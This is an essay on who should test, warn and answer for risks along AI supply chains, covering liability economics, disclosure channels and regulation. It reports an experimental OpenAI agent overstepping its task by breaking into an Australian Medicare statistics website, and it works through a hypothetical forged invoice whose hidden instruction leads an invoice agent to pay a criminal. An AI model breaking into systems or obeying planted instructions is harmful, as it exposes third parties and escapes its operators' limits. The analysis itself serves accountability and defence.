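Epoch AI's latest estimate, published on 16 October in *Open-weight models*, covers only cybersecurity and puts the lag at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in that estimate was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, when GLM-5.2 led, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between their estimates isn't good evidence that the gap widened between July and October. AISI cautions that its result does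 not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Half a year can be enough to repair important systems, but a weaker model may also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro can sometimes succeed, and not if they all get stuck at the same step.

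Open-weight models are already good enough for some serious attacks. Epoch reported on 29 October that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Someone running the model on their own machines could do the same without Z.ai knowing.

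Outsiders can still test what an open-weight model can do. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both do this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Independent researchers can run their own tests, and providers can follow public code and benchmark results to learn what people have added to their models.

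It is much harder to see what people do with the model. An operator has its own logs, a cloud company may have some records of the machines it rents out, and a victim may notice an attack. None of them can see activity across all users the way a provider can through an API. Cloud companies could look for signs of misuse, but Goemans and colleagues warn of serious technical, legal and commercial obstacles, including customers' rights to privacy.

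Government reviews may also miss open-weight models, whose providers can do the least after release. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for checking certain closed models for cyber risk apparently did not yet cover open ones.

### Should whoever builds the harness test it?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the duty to assess a system's capability should fall on the party with control and foresight. The party that assembles a harness chooses the tools, instructions and tests, and is best placed to foresee what they add to the model, so it should assess the resulting system. Current law has no clear category for this party, and because a harness uses no training compute, the EU's compute test for modifiers doesn't cover this party either.

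*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also argues for auditing the harness directly. It notes that popular programming harnesses come both from model providers, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and from other companies, such as Cursor. Anthropic can test Claude and Claude Code together before release because it controls both, but a provider may never see the finished system when another company builds the harness.

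The duty that Riegler and colleagues propose would fall only on people who report or rely on capability figures, such as evaluators, companies that integrate models into products, and buyers who test them. It is meant to make those figures accurate. It would not stop a criminal from building a harness, so they accept that restricting access to some models remains necessary. They leave open who should pay if a harness causes harm.

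Riegler and colleagues still want providers to publish their test results and disclose the test conditions. The results should be presented as a lower bound on what a model can do, because other people may get more from it than its provider did. They also want providers to keep monitoring models where they can and to test open-weight models especially thoroughly before release. They concede that restricting access may be prudent when nobody can say how much more others will get from a model.

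Goemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They answer the objection that base models still set the limit by saying that controls on models should be "complemented rather than replaced". They would give some responsibility to companies whose systems are significantly more capable than the underlying model, and mostly leave the makers of ordinary products to existing law.

Both papers therefore support giving duties to providers and to at least some harness builders, but they differ more over which builders. Goemans and colleagues' approach would spare the regional bank an expensive and pointless search for superhuman hacking skills in its invoice agent. But a company may not know its system has crossed the threshold until it tests the system. As a reasonable compromise, every serious harness builder could run a cheap comparison of the model with and without the harness on tasks relevant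 to its product, and do more only if the difference is large or the product is for a dangerous field such as finding software flaws.

A company can build a harness without having everything it needs to assess the result. ARC Prize could measure how much Astra gained from keeping its hidden reasoning between requests, but it could not read that reasoning. A builder with only API access can't read a model's hidden reasoning either, and it can't remove the provider's safeguards. The builder needs the provider to explain which tools, computing budgets and safeguards were used in the provider's own tests. Otherwise, the builder may mistake an ability the provider already knew about for a new one.

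## Does what the provider knows reach the operator?

A provider can pass on what it knows in several ways. The regional bank with the invoice agent might receive any of these:

| Channel | What it contains | When it arrives | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, safeguards and the provider's judgement of the risk | Usually on release day | Decide whether to allow the model, and what to test first |
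| Technical documentation | Instructions for using the model, its known limits, changes between versions | At release and with updates | Configure the agent, and repeat tests after a change |
| Contract | Who pays for failures, who keeps which data, what uses are allowed | Before the bank signs | Negotiate, insure against the loss, or refuse |
| Early access | The model itself, under restrictions | Weeks or months before general release, by invitation | Look for flaws in its own systems and repair them |
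| Threat report | How criminals have misused the provider's models | Often weeks or months after the provider notices | Look for the same methods in its own records |
| Incident notice | What a model or an attacker did to the bank | After the provider finds out and decides to tell | Close the hole, replace passwords, warn its customers |

System cards and technical documentation go to every customer, so they contain little about any particular one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives the example of a bank. The provider can document known biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks of using the model in Frankfurt differ from those in London. The bank has to work that out, though a good system card helps it choose what to test. If the card reports that the model sometimes bypasses permission controls, the bank can try to provoke that behaviour in a copy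 of its payment system before letting the agent handle real money.

The bank also needs to know what instructions its agent already has. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, points out that every company in a supply chain can add one but can see only its own. Suppose the bank tells the agent to ask a human whenever a supplier's account details change, while the vendor has told it to avoid unnecessary questions so that the product feels quick. The agent may then skip some of the bank's checks, and the bank could not tell why from its own settings.

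### How much providers publish

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, scored ten AI companies and groups on how much they disclosed about subjects including training data, labour, computing power, capabilities, risks, safeguards against those risks, distribution and usage policies. A developer can score highly by disclosing a lot, even if its model is unsafe.

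In 2023 the developers earned an average of 62% of the available points for capabilities, but only 24% for risks and 26% for mitigations. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 100% for capabilities and 57% for risks, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 80% and 29%. A bank choosing between models could therefore learn much more about their capabilities than about their risks. Those scores are three years old, and both companies now publish long accounts of their tests for dangerous capabilities.

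The average score across all companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies may have become much more secretive, but the researchers also designed new indicators for 2025, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. The 2025 scores are easier to interpret than the change. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so the other twelve companies averaged about 36.

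IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about the providers of the most capable models, who have more to lose by revealing their training methods to competitors.

### What the contract says about failure

Providers' standard contract terms in 2023 mostly protected the provider rather than obliging it to tell customers about problems. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their models "as is", which means the customer accepts any faults, including undiscovered ones. They also disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy and excluded most kinds of damages. They generally limited any remaining liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid.

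Suppose the bank has paid $3,000 for a model when its agent sends $40,000 to a thief. Under terms that cap liability at the price paid, the bank could recover at most $3,000, and it might recover nothing if the terms excluded that kind of loss. Anthropic's terms also went furthest in making customers cover the provider's losses. A business using its API had to indemnify Anthropic against essentially any claim related to that use, even if the business had followed the terms.

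The institute wanted the EU's AI Act to put duties on model providers. It was responding to people who thought duties on the final product would be enough, because customers would then demand safety information from their suppliers. The contracts are good evidence that small customers would struggle to get this information, since a company that can't get a promise that the product works is unlikely to get the provider's unpublished test results. A large bank has more bargaining power. The comparison of contracts dates from 2023, so any bank would need to check its current contract before relying on it.

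For the invoice agent, a promise of prompt notice may be the most useful thing the bank can negotiate. The bank could require its vendor to report any security incident or change of model within a day of learning about it. The vendor can keep that promise only if it has a similar one from the provider.

### Why the information stops

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what one party can see along a supply chain its *accountability horizon*. The provider has one as well as the bank, since it may know that the vendor has an account without knowing that the bank exists. A provider that wants to warn everyone may therefore have no list of whom to warn. Cen and colleagues found that the links between AI companies remain poorly documented, so nobody else is likely to have such a list either.

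A warning must therefore often pass through several companies, and it can arrive late or not at all even if none of them behaves especially badly. Suppose it goes from the provider to a cloud company, then to the vendor, then to the bank, and each sender has an 80% chance of passing it on. The bank's chance of hearing it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If each sender also spends five days checking the warning before passing it on, it arrives after 15 days.

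*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, though it doesn't measure this. A provider that describes a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also tells its rivals how good the model is.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, try to reduce this problem by sending different information to different recipients. Governments would get details of training runs and upcoming models. Other developers and independent experts would get only information about risks, incidents and safeguards, including "near misses" that caused no harm. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. This is a sensible incentive for them, but it doesn't directly help the regional bank, which develops no frontier models and isn't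 among the proposed recipients. The bank would depend on the government to pass on what it needed.

Fear of liability is another obstacle. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence a regulator can use against it, while one that barely monitors can plausibly say it didn't know. The paper is discussing regulated companies that use AI, such as the bank, but a provider has much the same incentive. A law that punished companies only for what they knew could discourage them from monitoring.

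Sometimes a supplier has nothing to pass on, because it does not realise that it has created a risk or because the risk comes from the way two suppliers' components interact. In the example of the conflicting system prompts, neither the bank nor the vendor knows anything alarming. They would have to compare their instructions to see the problem.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long a notice can take. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products and was not intended for release. According to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

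The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that the agency Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's test, so it would have received no warning through a system card or contract and needed an incident notice.

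Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. The break-in took place early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of old test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face incident. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

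News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. For at least 29, it knew but had not told Services Australia. The news spent the last nine days moving through the Australian government.

The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because the hole in the website stayed open and someone else could have used it. If the chance of another attacker finding it were 1% each day (an invented figure), the chance of at least one finding it over 29 days would be about 25%. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that others could have managed it.

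Kwon told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that it was better to tell them early, "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. If so, the affected agency depended completely on OpenAI, which had caused the problem, to tell it about the breach.

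Kwon's lesson seems right, but early notices will contain mistakes. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but in a public statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use. The provider should therefore mark provisional findings in its first notice, and the recipient should replace its credentials anyway if that is easy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised immediate notices and regular updates in future.

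By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. That is a serious effort, though a company could avoid some of the cost by monitoring its agents as they work.

The government also ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendations created no reporting duty and set no start date. The government has announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing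 to notify it rapidly. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would reduce the fear of liability.

The government withheld the full review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested national security was the reason. The tabled messages are so far the best public evidence of what went wrong inside the government. They also show that officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Governments, like companies, may have reasons to control when the public hears about a breach.

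### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some operators a much better warning than Services Australia got. These operators could use Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, partly at Anthropic's expense, before criminals could get anything similar. Anthropic mainly admitted organisations to the project that build or maintain critical software.

Choosing the makers of widely used software makes sense because, with a limited number of places, Anthropic could protect more people that way. When a browser's maker finds and repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, while a bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system protects only itself and its customers.

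But this leaves out software that only one organisation uses. Nobody in Glasswing has a reason to examine the harness that connects the regional bank's agent to its supplier database. The large American banks with access to Mythos could examine their own systems, though the many weaknesses they reportedly found may have taken much longer to repair than to find. Smaller banks had to rely on what the larger ones told them. A private company decided who got this protection, and it excluded some competitors of the organisations it chose.

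Repairs also create a danger for anyone slow to install them. Attackers can see from an update what the maker has changed, which is how Epoch AI's researchers could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He may have been speaking loosely, but even if the true gap were 100 hours, a bank that installed updates once a month would be exposed for most of the time between an update's release and its installation.

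The Australian government told its agencies that they don't need early access. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes known flaws, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous. It told agencies to follow existing security guidance and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports.

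This is good advice for a regional bank with old systems and a long list of uninstalled updates. It costs little to follow and requires no secret information. It is less convincing for flaws that nobody has found yet. In October, several Australian government websites had to go offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. An agency can't install an update for a flaw before someone has found it, so somebody with access to a strong model still needs to look for unknown flaws.

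### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Providers who choose whom to warn will miss people and may favour their partners. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the US government run a clearing house instead. The paper uses *dual-use capability* to mean a dangerous capability that may also help defenders.

The process would start with a *finder*, such as a provider or an independent researcher, who sends evidence of a capability to a *coordinator* in the government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to *defenders*, mainly agencies responsible for that type of danger, who would investigate and respond. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears about the capability. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw commonly tells the software's maker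 privately and gives it time to prepare a fix.

Suppose a provider discovers in testing that its new model can break into payment software that hundreds of banks use. The provider reports this to the coordinator, who alerts the agency responsible for banks. The agency contacts the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and the agency tells every bank to install it by Friday. The provider publishes its findings the following week. The regional bank gets the instruction in time to act on it, even though it has no contract with the provider and never learns how the attack works.

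O'Brien and colleagues identify several obstacles to reporting in 2024. Experts did not agree on which capabilities were dangerous enough to report, companies had reasons not to report them, and no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deception by AI models. Vague definitions could also lead companies that fear punishment for silence to report everything, and a coordinator who receives thousands of trivial warnings may overlook a serious one.

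Parts of the system now exist. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in encryption in December 2026, the warning went from the companies to the US government and then to operators, a path similar to the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed. But the system is incomplete. The proposal built on a 2023 presidential order that required developers to report test results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI sent its notices directly to more than 100 affected organisations, and the one to Services Australia shows how badly that can work.

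A clearing house would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. A coordinator with staff on duty at night could have prevented most of the nine-day delay inside the Australian government, and a strict reporting deadline could have prevented most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew and said nothing. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, because both work only once someone has found something to report.

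The most serious objection is that warning more people also spreads the danger. Every recipient might leak the details or have them stolen. If each of n recipients independently has a chance q of leaking, the chance that the secret survives is

(1 − q)^n

If 50 organisations share a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is about a 60% chance that it won't leak. If 5,000 banks share it, a leak is practically certain.

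The same formula shows when it makes sense to stop keeping the secret. The first recipient lowers the chance that the secret holds by one percentage point, but the 200th lowers it by only about 0.14 points, because the secret has probably leaked by then. Stopping at several hundred recipients is therefore hard to justify, since attackers may well know the details while thousands of operators do not. It would usually be better to tell a small group who can make repairs, then tell everyone else at the same time when the repairs are ready.

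This objection applies mostly to the details of an attack. An instruction to install an update or replace an encryption system gives attackers much less information than a working exploit does, so a coordinator can send the instruction to thousands of operators and the details to a few dozen software makers. Even so, attackers learn from the instruction where to look. An operator may also need some details to find out whether someone has already attacked it. After the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, a clearing house could have privately sent security teams the network addresses that Anthropic did not publish, accepting some risk that the attackers would find out and change their methods.

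All this assumes that someone reads the message. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The regional bank could give its vendor, its regulator and the providers whose models it uses a contact who answers at night, and occasionally send that contact a test message to see how long a reply takes.

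## Does knowing first create a duty to act?

For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into an Australian government website but did not tell the agency that ran the site. Most people would agree that OpenAI should have spoken up sooner, but they would give different reasons: it knew about the breach, its own agent had caused it, or the agency stood to lose from the delay. It hardly matters which reason is right in this case, but it does for many other AI risks, where the reasons support placing the duty on different parties.

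Knowledge alone rarely creates a legal duty to help. In English and American common law, a stranger who sees someone drowning generally has no duty to attempt a rescue, however easy it would be. A provider differs from a stranger because it built the model and sells access to it. Its knowledge still matters, but mostly in combination with what it can do and who will suffer if it does nothing.

### Knowledge, control and loss

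Suppose a provider finds in testing that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in scanned documents. A regional bank uses an invoice agent that runs on this model. The vendor that sold the bank the agent wrote the harness and let the agent pay new accounts without anyone's approval. A criminal sends the bank a forged invoice with a hidden instruction, and the agent sends the criminal $40,000.

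If the duty to prevent this follows knowledge, it belongs to the provider, because only the provider knew about the weakness. If it follows control over the risk, it falls most strongly on the vendor, which could have made the agent stop at any new account with a few lines of code. If it belongs to whoever bears the loss, it falls on the bank, which lost the money.

A party that knows about a danger can often warn others with little effort, and can't later claim to have been surprised. But knowing about a danger doesn't give a party the ability to remove it. A security researcher who read the provider's test results would know as much about the weakness as the provider does, but nobody would expect her to repair the bank's agent.

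Control seems a better basis for a duty to prevent harm, because it makes little sense to require a party to do what it can't. But the vendor had no particular reason to use its control. Control also comes in degrees. The provider could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions, and the bank could have asked for a limit on payments.

A party that will bear the loss has a reason to be careful even if no law requires it to be, but sometimes it can do little to prevent the loss. If the thief had instead used the agent to steal customers' records, the customers would have borne much of the loss, though they hadn't chosen the model, the vendor or the settings.

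*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites an argument by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. Applied strictly, this would excuse everyone in the example, since the provider couldn't change the vendor's settings and the vendor didn't know about the weakness. But one party can share what it knows with another, and if the provider had emailed the vendor about the weakness, the vendor would have had both knowledge and control.

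The paper would leave the main responsibility with the regulated firm, here the bank, and give the others a share according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fair, but it doesn't specify how much each of them should spend on prevention.

### The cheapest way to prevent a loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to answer that question in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention, so the burden should usually fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the loss most cheaply.

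Courts had already reasoned similarly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse skipping a cheap and useful test on the grounds that its competitors skip it too.

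The vendor is probably the least-cost avoider of the forged invoice, because its few lines of code cost far less than retraining a model. But it could not have known how much those lines were worth. To deal with this problem, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that the loss fall on the party in the best position both to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. A court that follows them only has to choose the party that should work out the right precautions, instead of working them out itself.

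For the forged invoice, that party is the vendor once the provider has shared its test results, and perhaps nobody before then. For a model that can help design a pathogen, it is the provider from the start, because the provider has the test results and can restrict or withhold the model. A bank that uses the model to read invoices can't restrict or withhold it for anyone else.

Some invented numbers show what happens when both sides can do something useful. A hundred operators use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs €20m. The expected loss is

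100 × 1% × €20m = €20m a year

The provider can spend €4m testing the model and fixing the problems it finds, which removes 60% of the risk. The operators can limit what their agents are allowed to do, which costs them €2m in total and halves whatever risk remains.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €20m | €20m |
| The provider tests | €4m | €8m | €12m |
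| The operators limit permissions | €2m | €10m | €12m |
| Both | €6m | €4m | €10m |
| Each operator repeats the provider's tests, with no limits on permissions | €50m | €8m | €58m |

The two parties tie as least-cost avoider, since relying on either one alone would cost €12m, €2m more than having both act.

The last row shows why operators shouldn't have to repeat the provider's work. The tests cost each operator €0.5m and reduce its expected loss by only €120,000 a year. An operator would need to face a possible loss of more than about €83m before its own tests were worth the money. The provider pays once and all 100 operators benefit. If only 30 operators used the model, even the provider's tests would cost more than they saved, so the case for a costly duty to test is stronger for a provider with many customers. (A model that could cause a catastrophe is an exception, because one customer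 might be enough.)

Acting together isn't always best either. The €10m total depends on the operators' limits halving the risk left after testing. If the limits prevented only accidents that testing would have prevented anyway, the total with both would be €14m, worse than with either alone. That could happen if a provider and a bank each paid for similar filters that caught the same forged invoices. A limit on payments is less likely to duplicate the provider's work, because it reduces the loss even when the model does something nobody predicted.

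In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell examined how legal rules affect the care that both sides take. If the provider had to compensate operators for every accident, whatever the operators had done, they would have no financial reason to spend €2m on limits. If the provider never had to pay, it would have little reason to spend €4m on tests.

One solution is to make the provider pay only if it fails to take reasonable care. It then runs the tests, because they cost less than the losses it would otherwise cover. The operators bear the remaining €8m, so they spend €2m to save €4m. But Shavell pointed out a weakness in such rules. A provider that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how widely to sell its model.

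Without a legal duty, the operators might not pay for the tests. The tests save them €12m if they take no precautions of their own, so each could pay the provider an extra €40,000 and still come out ahead. But an operator benefits from the tests whether or not it pays, and it can't easily tell whether the provider did them well. The provider and operators would also have little reason to pay to prevent losses that fall on outsiders. Outsiders may not be able to bargain for protection either. Hugging Face, for example, could not have negotiated with OpenAI over the safety of a test it didn't know about. The case for a legal duty is therefore strongest when the people at risk have no contract with anyone who can reduce that risk.

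### When is a warning enough?

A provider that knows about a danger but can't remove it can at least tell someone who can. American product liability law has long required manufacturers to give such warnings. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of that law, treats a product as defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without that warning.

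The duty can continue after the sale. Under the *Restatement*, a seller should warn if four conditions hold: it knows or ought to know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people who need the warning and assume they are unaware of the danger; it can reach them in a way that lets them act; and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. It is unsettled how far these rules apply to AI models, but they are a useful guide to what a provider ought to do.

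In the invoice example, the provider has the vendor's contact details, and the vendor doesn't know about the weakness but could add a check within a day. The provider clearly should warn the vendor. Its duty to the bank is less clear, because it may not know that the bank uses its model.

A warning to an intermediary is sometimes enough. The manufacturer of a prescription drug normally warns the doctor and relies on the doctor to talk to the patient. This makes sense because the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe the drug. But if no doctor considers each patient individually in a mass vaccination programme, the manufacturer may have to make sure patients are warned directly.

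A similar rule applies to raw materials. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier may rely on its buyer to warn people further along the supply chain. But the supplier must have warned the buyer, or known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the danger, and it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass on the warning.

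If the vendor sets up each customer's agent and chooses the permissions, it is in a position like the doctor's, because it can protect the bank by changing a setting. But if it sells the agent through a website and lets customers choose their own permissions, nobody is doing the doctor's job, and the provider should publish the warning or require the vendor to pass it on. The vendor also has a reason to stay silent that a doctor usually lacks. A bank that hears about the weakness may cancel its contract, so it is less reasonable for the provider to assume the vendor will pass on the warning.

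A warning also can't replace a cheap repair. If the provider could block most hidden instructions for €100,000, it would be wasteful to warn 100 operators instead and leave them to spend €20,000 each, or €2m in total, on their own protection. Under the *Restatement*, a seller should likewise adopt a reasonable safer design where one exists, not just warn. Some warnings are useless to their recipients. If a bank learns that its model can help design a pathogen, it can stop using the model, but this won't stop anyone else from designing one.

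### Rules for the downstream company alone

A government might simplify matters by putting the whole duty on the company closest to the final use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that this can make a product less safe than no rule at all. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares it to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they expect the restaurants to catch any problems.

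In the model, a provider first chooses how much to invest in the safety and performance of a general-purpose AI model. A downstream developer then adapts it for a particular market and can invest more in both. A better product brings in more revenue, which the companies share, but each further improvement costs more than the last. The government can set a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the final product or both. A company that doesn't want to meet the minimum can leave the market, in which case neither company earns anything.

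An earlier version of the paper contains an example that leaves out performance. Let g be the level of safety the provider reaches and s the level of the final product. Revenue is equal to s. If the companies split it equally, their profits are

provider: s/2 − g²

downstream developer: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company does best by contributing 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

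Now suppose the government requires the final product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but requires nothing of the provider. The product was already safer than that, but the provider can now invest nothing and leave the downstream developer to supply all 0.49. The developer still makes a profit of about 0.005, so it stays in the market. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

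A somewhat lower minimum would do more damage. With these numbers, the provider prefers to invest nothing whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50, and the product then only just meets the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, and one moderately above 0.50 would make the product safer but leave the downstream developer with no profit. This is why Laufer and colleagues call the harmful rules *weak*, meaning that the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached on their own.

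Rules for both companies can work much better. Suppose the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1. Each company then contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25. Both earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe.

The companies need a law to make them do something profitable because they can't trust each other. If the provider voluntarily invested 0.5, the downstream developer would do best to add only 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.3125, while the provider's profit would fall to 0.125. The provider expects this, so it doesn't make the investment. A rule that binds both companies removes the temptation to invest less.

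In the version with safety alone, Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies gain from suitable small increases above their unregulated contributions, as long as each receives some of the revenue. The minimums can't be so high that a company gives up. Regulating both companies can still backfire if the rule is weak and falls mainly on the downstream developer. A rule for the provider alone never backfires in the model, but it achieves less. Requiring only the provider to reach 0.5 would raise the product's safety to 0.75 and leave the provider worse off.

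These results depend on treating safety as one quantity that either company can supply. That may be roughly true of a filter for hidden instructions, which the provider or the vendor could build. It isn't true of tests on a model without its safeguards, because the vendor can't run them. If the provider stopped running them, it could not count on anyone downstream to make up for it. The product might fail to meet the minimum, or regulators might not notice that anything was missing.

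Laufer and colleagues also assume in their model that customers pay more for a safer product and that downstream developers never make a product less safe. Neither is always true. Customers may not notice that a product is unsafe until something goes wrong, and fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safeguards, as the paper acknowledges in a note. The profits in the model also exclude harm to anyone else.

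Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law and can't be used to choose between liability, audits and taxes. Nor is the model evidence that a provider has ever cut its safety work because of a rule for its customers. It does show that good intentions and full compliance aren't enough, since every company in the example obeys the law and the product still gets worse. Anyone proposing duties for banks or vendors should therefore say what will keep the providers working on safety.

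### What 272 experts think

Experts on AI risk mostly want the provider to carry a large share of the responsibility. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others said, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

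The experts rated seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons and dangerous capabilities, on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that deploy AI received moderate to high ratings. Users and members of the public affected by AI received moderate ratings at most, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

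The experts therefore did not think those who bear the loss should carry most of the duty. One of them wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues add that deployers or users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This argument is good for pathogens and large cyberattacks but much weaker for the $40,000 payment, which the bank or its vendor could have stopped at the last moment.

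The ratings can't settle who should have which duty, partly because the researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected one rating for all three. One expert might have given providers a 5 because they are able to reduce a risk, and another because they ought to, even if it would be difficult. Someone deciding where to place a duty needs to know which of these the experts meant.

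The researchers also didn't ask what precautions would cost or whether they would work. In the example with 100 operators, an expert could rate the provider 5 and the operators 4 without knowing whether it is worth having both act. The ratings aren't shares of a fixed total, so a high rating for one party doesn't reduce what anyone else should do.

It is also unclear which rating applies to the regional bank. The study defines a deployer as an organisation that implements AI in its products, services or internal work, and a user as one that relies on AI without significantly modifying it. A bank that buys a finished invoice agent could fit either definition.

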